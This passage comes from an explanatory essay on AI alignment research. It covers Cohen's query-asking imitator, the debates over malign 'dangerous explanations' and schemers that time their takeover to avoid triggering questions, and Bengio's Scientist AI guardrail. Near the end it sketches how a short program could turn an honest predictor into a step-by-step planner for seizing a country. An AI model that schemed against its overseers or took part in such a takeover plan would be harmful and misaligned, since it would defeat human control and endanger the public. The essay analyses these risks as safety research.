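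Running such planners also carries a risk that the theorem does not cover. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that presented the method, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that a malign explanation might attack through the physical side effects of computing it. Asking the demonstrator can't prevent that, because the attack would not happen through the action the learner chooses. The best remedy she knew of was encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

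### How much weight do dangerous explanations have?

Paul Christiano described a case in which the imitator would need to ask a great many questions. Suppose it has 1,000 explanations, one of them correct, and faces 1,000 decisions. On each decision, all the remaining explanations but one predict the same action, and the exception implies that this action would be catastrophic. The exception is a different explanation each time, so it is the correct one exactly once, and on that decision the action really is catastrophic. The imitator can't tell in advance which decision this is, so it has to ask about all of them. In such cases, the number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w$.

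Cohen accepted this conclusion, and added that the bound he had proved was even worse. But he thought the case was unrealistic, because most wrong explanations of a person lead to wrong predictions almost immediately. If each question eliminated half of them, 20 questions would reduce a million explanations to one. The exceptions would be dangerous explanations that match the demonstrator until an important moment. The number of questions needed would then depend on how much weight these explanations have compared with the correct one.

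Kosoy sketched a version of the method that makes this comparison explicit. Suppose there are two possible actions and every explanation predicts one of them with certainty. The correct explanation has a starting weight of at least $\delta$, and the dangerous explanations have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon$. The imitator acts without asking if the explanations that predict one action outweigh the others by more than $\varepsilon$, because the dangerous explanations can't then have changed the result. It also acts if all the remaining explanations agree. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is roughly

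$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand and $\delta$ is one in a million, this comes to about 1,000 questions, which a patient demonstrator could answer. Christiano agreed that Kosoy's version settled how many questions a Bayesian imitator needs if people behave predictably. But he thought there was a significant chance that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more. The imitator might then need about $10^{30}$ questions, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion questions a second. When people's behaviour is partly random, he expected the number of questions to grow with the square of $\varepsilon/\delta$.

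Cohen hoped that many dangerous explanations would depart from the demonstrator's behaviour at the same moment, because some moments are much better than others for seizing control. A single question could then eliminate them all. Christiano replied that a competent schemer with another opportunity would avoid a moment when so many others were likely to trigger a question. Christiano's reply seems stronger, since the method protects people best when many explanations depart from the demonstrator's behaviour at once.

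If the correct explanation is shorter than any dangerous one, as Cohen thought, the ratio would be small. But Christiano pointed out that we may not need the method in that case, because we could just use the simplest explanation. Asking questions helps most when dangerous explanations have more weight than the correct one, but not astronomically more.

How small $\alpha$ must be depends on the same unknown weights. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Koen Holtman imagined ten billion explanations with equal starting weights. All but the correct one describe agents that behave well until the demonstrator is distracted, then kill him. If $\alpha$ is one in 10,000, the imitator keeps only 10,000 explanations, and the correct one has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The kept explanations would almost certainly agree on the attack, so the imitator would carry it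 out without asking. If $\alpha$ is below one in ten billion, the imitator keeps them all and has to ask, because the correct explanation disagrees with the rest.

Cohen agreed that $\alpha$ has to be small enough. He also said that wrong explanations eventually lose their weight, but Holtman replied that this might happen only after the demonstrator was dead. The guarantee therefore depends on estimating $w$ before the imitator starts, and Cohen et al. say they can't offer general guidance on how to do that.

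### Running one explanation or many

The imitator can keep up to $1/\alpha$ explanations, so an $\alpha$ of $2^{-100}$ might require it to run $2^{100}$ models at every step. Christiano expected efficient learning methods to run a single explanation most of the time. He likened training a neural network to searching for the most probable explanation, which leaves no alternatives to check that explanation against. An imitator that also had to run every serious alternative might need far more compute than its competitors.

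Kosoy suggested training several networks from different random starting points and consulting the demonstrator whenever the networks disagree. Hubinger replied that there is strong evidence that networks trained in the same way behave very similarly. Another participant, Vlad Mikulik, worried that the networks might all make the same mistakes and that none might closely resemble the demonstrator. The five driving networks that Sun and colleagues trained did share mistakes, which gives this worry some support. Cohen accepted Mikulik's point and claimed to have solved the problem only for ideal Bayesian learners. Mikulik still thought comparing several networks would be safer than trusting one, which is probably true as long as their agreement isn't taken as proof.

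Asking for help can be dangerous too. A self-driving car that meets something strange at high speed may have no time to wait for an answer. Christiano raised the possibility of many systems stopping to wait at once. If imitators ran most of a country's power grid and an unprecedented storm made them all uncertain, there might not be enough engineers to answer them.

### The price of staying close to the demonstrator

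Another commenter, Adam Shimi, objected that a pure imitator can't do much better than its demonstrator, so developers will have a strong incentive to abandon imitation if some other method produces superhuman AI. Cohen fully agreed.

The chess networks that beat the players they learned from don't answer this objection, because they won by making popular moves more often than the players did. An imitator that follows Cohen's method can't do this, since the guarantee depends on never taking an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would. If it were allowed to take good actions more often than the demonstrator, it could also take dangerous ones more often.

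One way around the limit might be to combine many imitations of a person into a more capable system, train a new imitator on that system, and repeat. Shimi worried the imitator might drift further from the person each time. Cohen thought that the guarantees for successive rounds could be combined, but that the bounds would grow. Another participant doubted that even accurate imitations would be a safe foundation, because people are not especially safe themselves.

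Cohen also suggested separating prediction from planning. He thinks the method prevents an inner agent from corrupting the forecasts. A developer could then add a planner that uses these forecasts to choose actions. The combined system could be more capable than any person, but the guarantee about imitating a demonstrator would not cover it.

### Explaining people instead of imitating them

Cohen later co-wrote *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, whose lead author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The paper proposes giving up imitation altogether and building a "Scientist AI" that explains human behaviour without imitating it. Its world model produces theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer to a question is to be true.

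Suppose the data contains a letter with the sentence "The treasurer is honest". An imitator learns that somebody might write this sentence, and may write it too. A Scientist AI would treat the letter as evidence and compare possible explanations for it, such as that the treasurer is honest or that she wrote it herself. It might infer that she is probably stealing, even if nobody in the data ever said so.

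The proposal includes several measures to prevent the system from developing aims. The training score does not depend on what the system's answers cause in the world, so training never rewards it for influencing events. The system can also answer questions about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. For example, it could forecast an election as though nobody would read the forecast. This removes an incentive to manipulate voters through the forecast, although the forecast may be less accurate once people read it.

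Training would also aim at a single correct solution, the probabilities that follow from the data and the prior, so Bengio and his colleagues expect more computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate. This solution covers unfamiliar contexts, which an ordinary prediction score leaves undetermined, because a Bayesian calculation gives a definite probability even for a situation that has never occurred.

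But the answer in such a situation depends heavily on the prior. If the prior gave too much weight to dangerous explanations, more computing power would only bring the system closer to an unsafe solution. The proposal is based on the expectation that honest theories will be favoured over those with hidden agendas. Cohen believed something close to this and Christiano doubted it, and the malign-prior argument is a reason to doubt it even for ideal predictors.

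### Developments in 2026

Bengio has become more confident in this approach. In January 2026 he told a reporter that his new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the Scientist AI.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. They want to limit goal-directedness and affordances while increasing intelligence. Of the four senses of "represent", they target aim. A system that understands the world in any depth would know what a takeover is and could probably work out how someone might achieve one.

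In June 2026, Bengio and 15 co-authors argued in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that the constraints that make a predictor accurate also make coordinated deception difficult. A lying witness has a similar problem, because a false story about one evening has to fit the restaurant bill, the taxi records and what everyone else saw. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the result as a mathematical framework for a system that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. This approach addresses deceptive alignment more directly than the 2021 method does, because it aims to prevent the inner agent from forming instead of overruling it.

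In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research, Bengio also argues that predictors with agency are an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This argument resembles the counting arguments about deceptive goals but reaches the opposite conclusion. It has a similar weakness, because the small share is reassuring only if training doesn't favour predictors with agency.

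The ELK in the talk's title stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a system to report what it knows instead of what a person would say. Bengio argues that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie, and that we can trust it when it is highly confident, though he does not claim to solve the problem fully. This may be enough for safety if people treat a missing answer as a warning, but treating it as permission to go ahead could lead to disaster even if the system is honest.

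### Turning a predictor into a planner

One proposed use of a Scientist AI is as a guardrail for a separate AI agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is too high. An abstract listed by Mila, the Quebec AI institute, describes a related method that searches for cautious but still plausible explanations.

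Suppose an agent is about to install a software update. Three explanations with weights of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03 give probabilities of harm of 0%, 1% and 40%. The weighted average is about 1.6%, so a guardrail that blocked anything above 5% would allow the update. A more cautious guardrail that acted on the 40% estimate would block it. Cohen's imitator is similarly cautious because it uses the lowest probability that any kept explanation gives to an action. The guardrail checks for a high probability of harm instead, so it doesn't need a demonstrator who has faced the same decision. But it does need a definition of harm and a way to recognise a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless.

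Bengio acknowledges that the guarantees about the predictor do not prevent someone from using it as part of an agentic system. Building such a system could be quite easy. A person who wanted to seize a country could list a hundred possible first steps, ask the predictor how likely each is to lead to success, choose the best, and repeat the process for the next step. A short program could automate this by supplying the goal and the available actions, while the predictor supplied the model of their effects. Together they would form a planning routine, even if the predictor answered every question truthfully and had no aim of its own.

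The guardrail's operators could refuse to answer questions from the public about seizing power. But removing its ability to answer them would weaken the guardrail, because it can't block a takeover without predicting where an agent's actions might lead.
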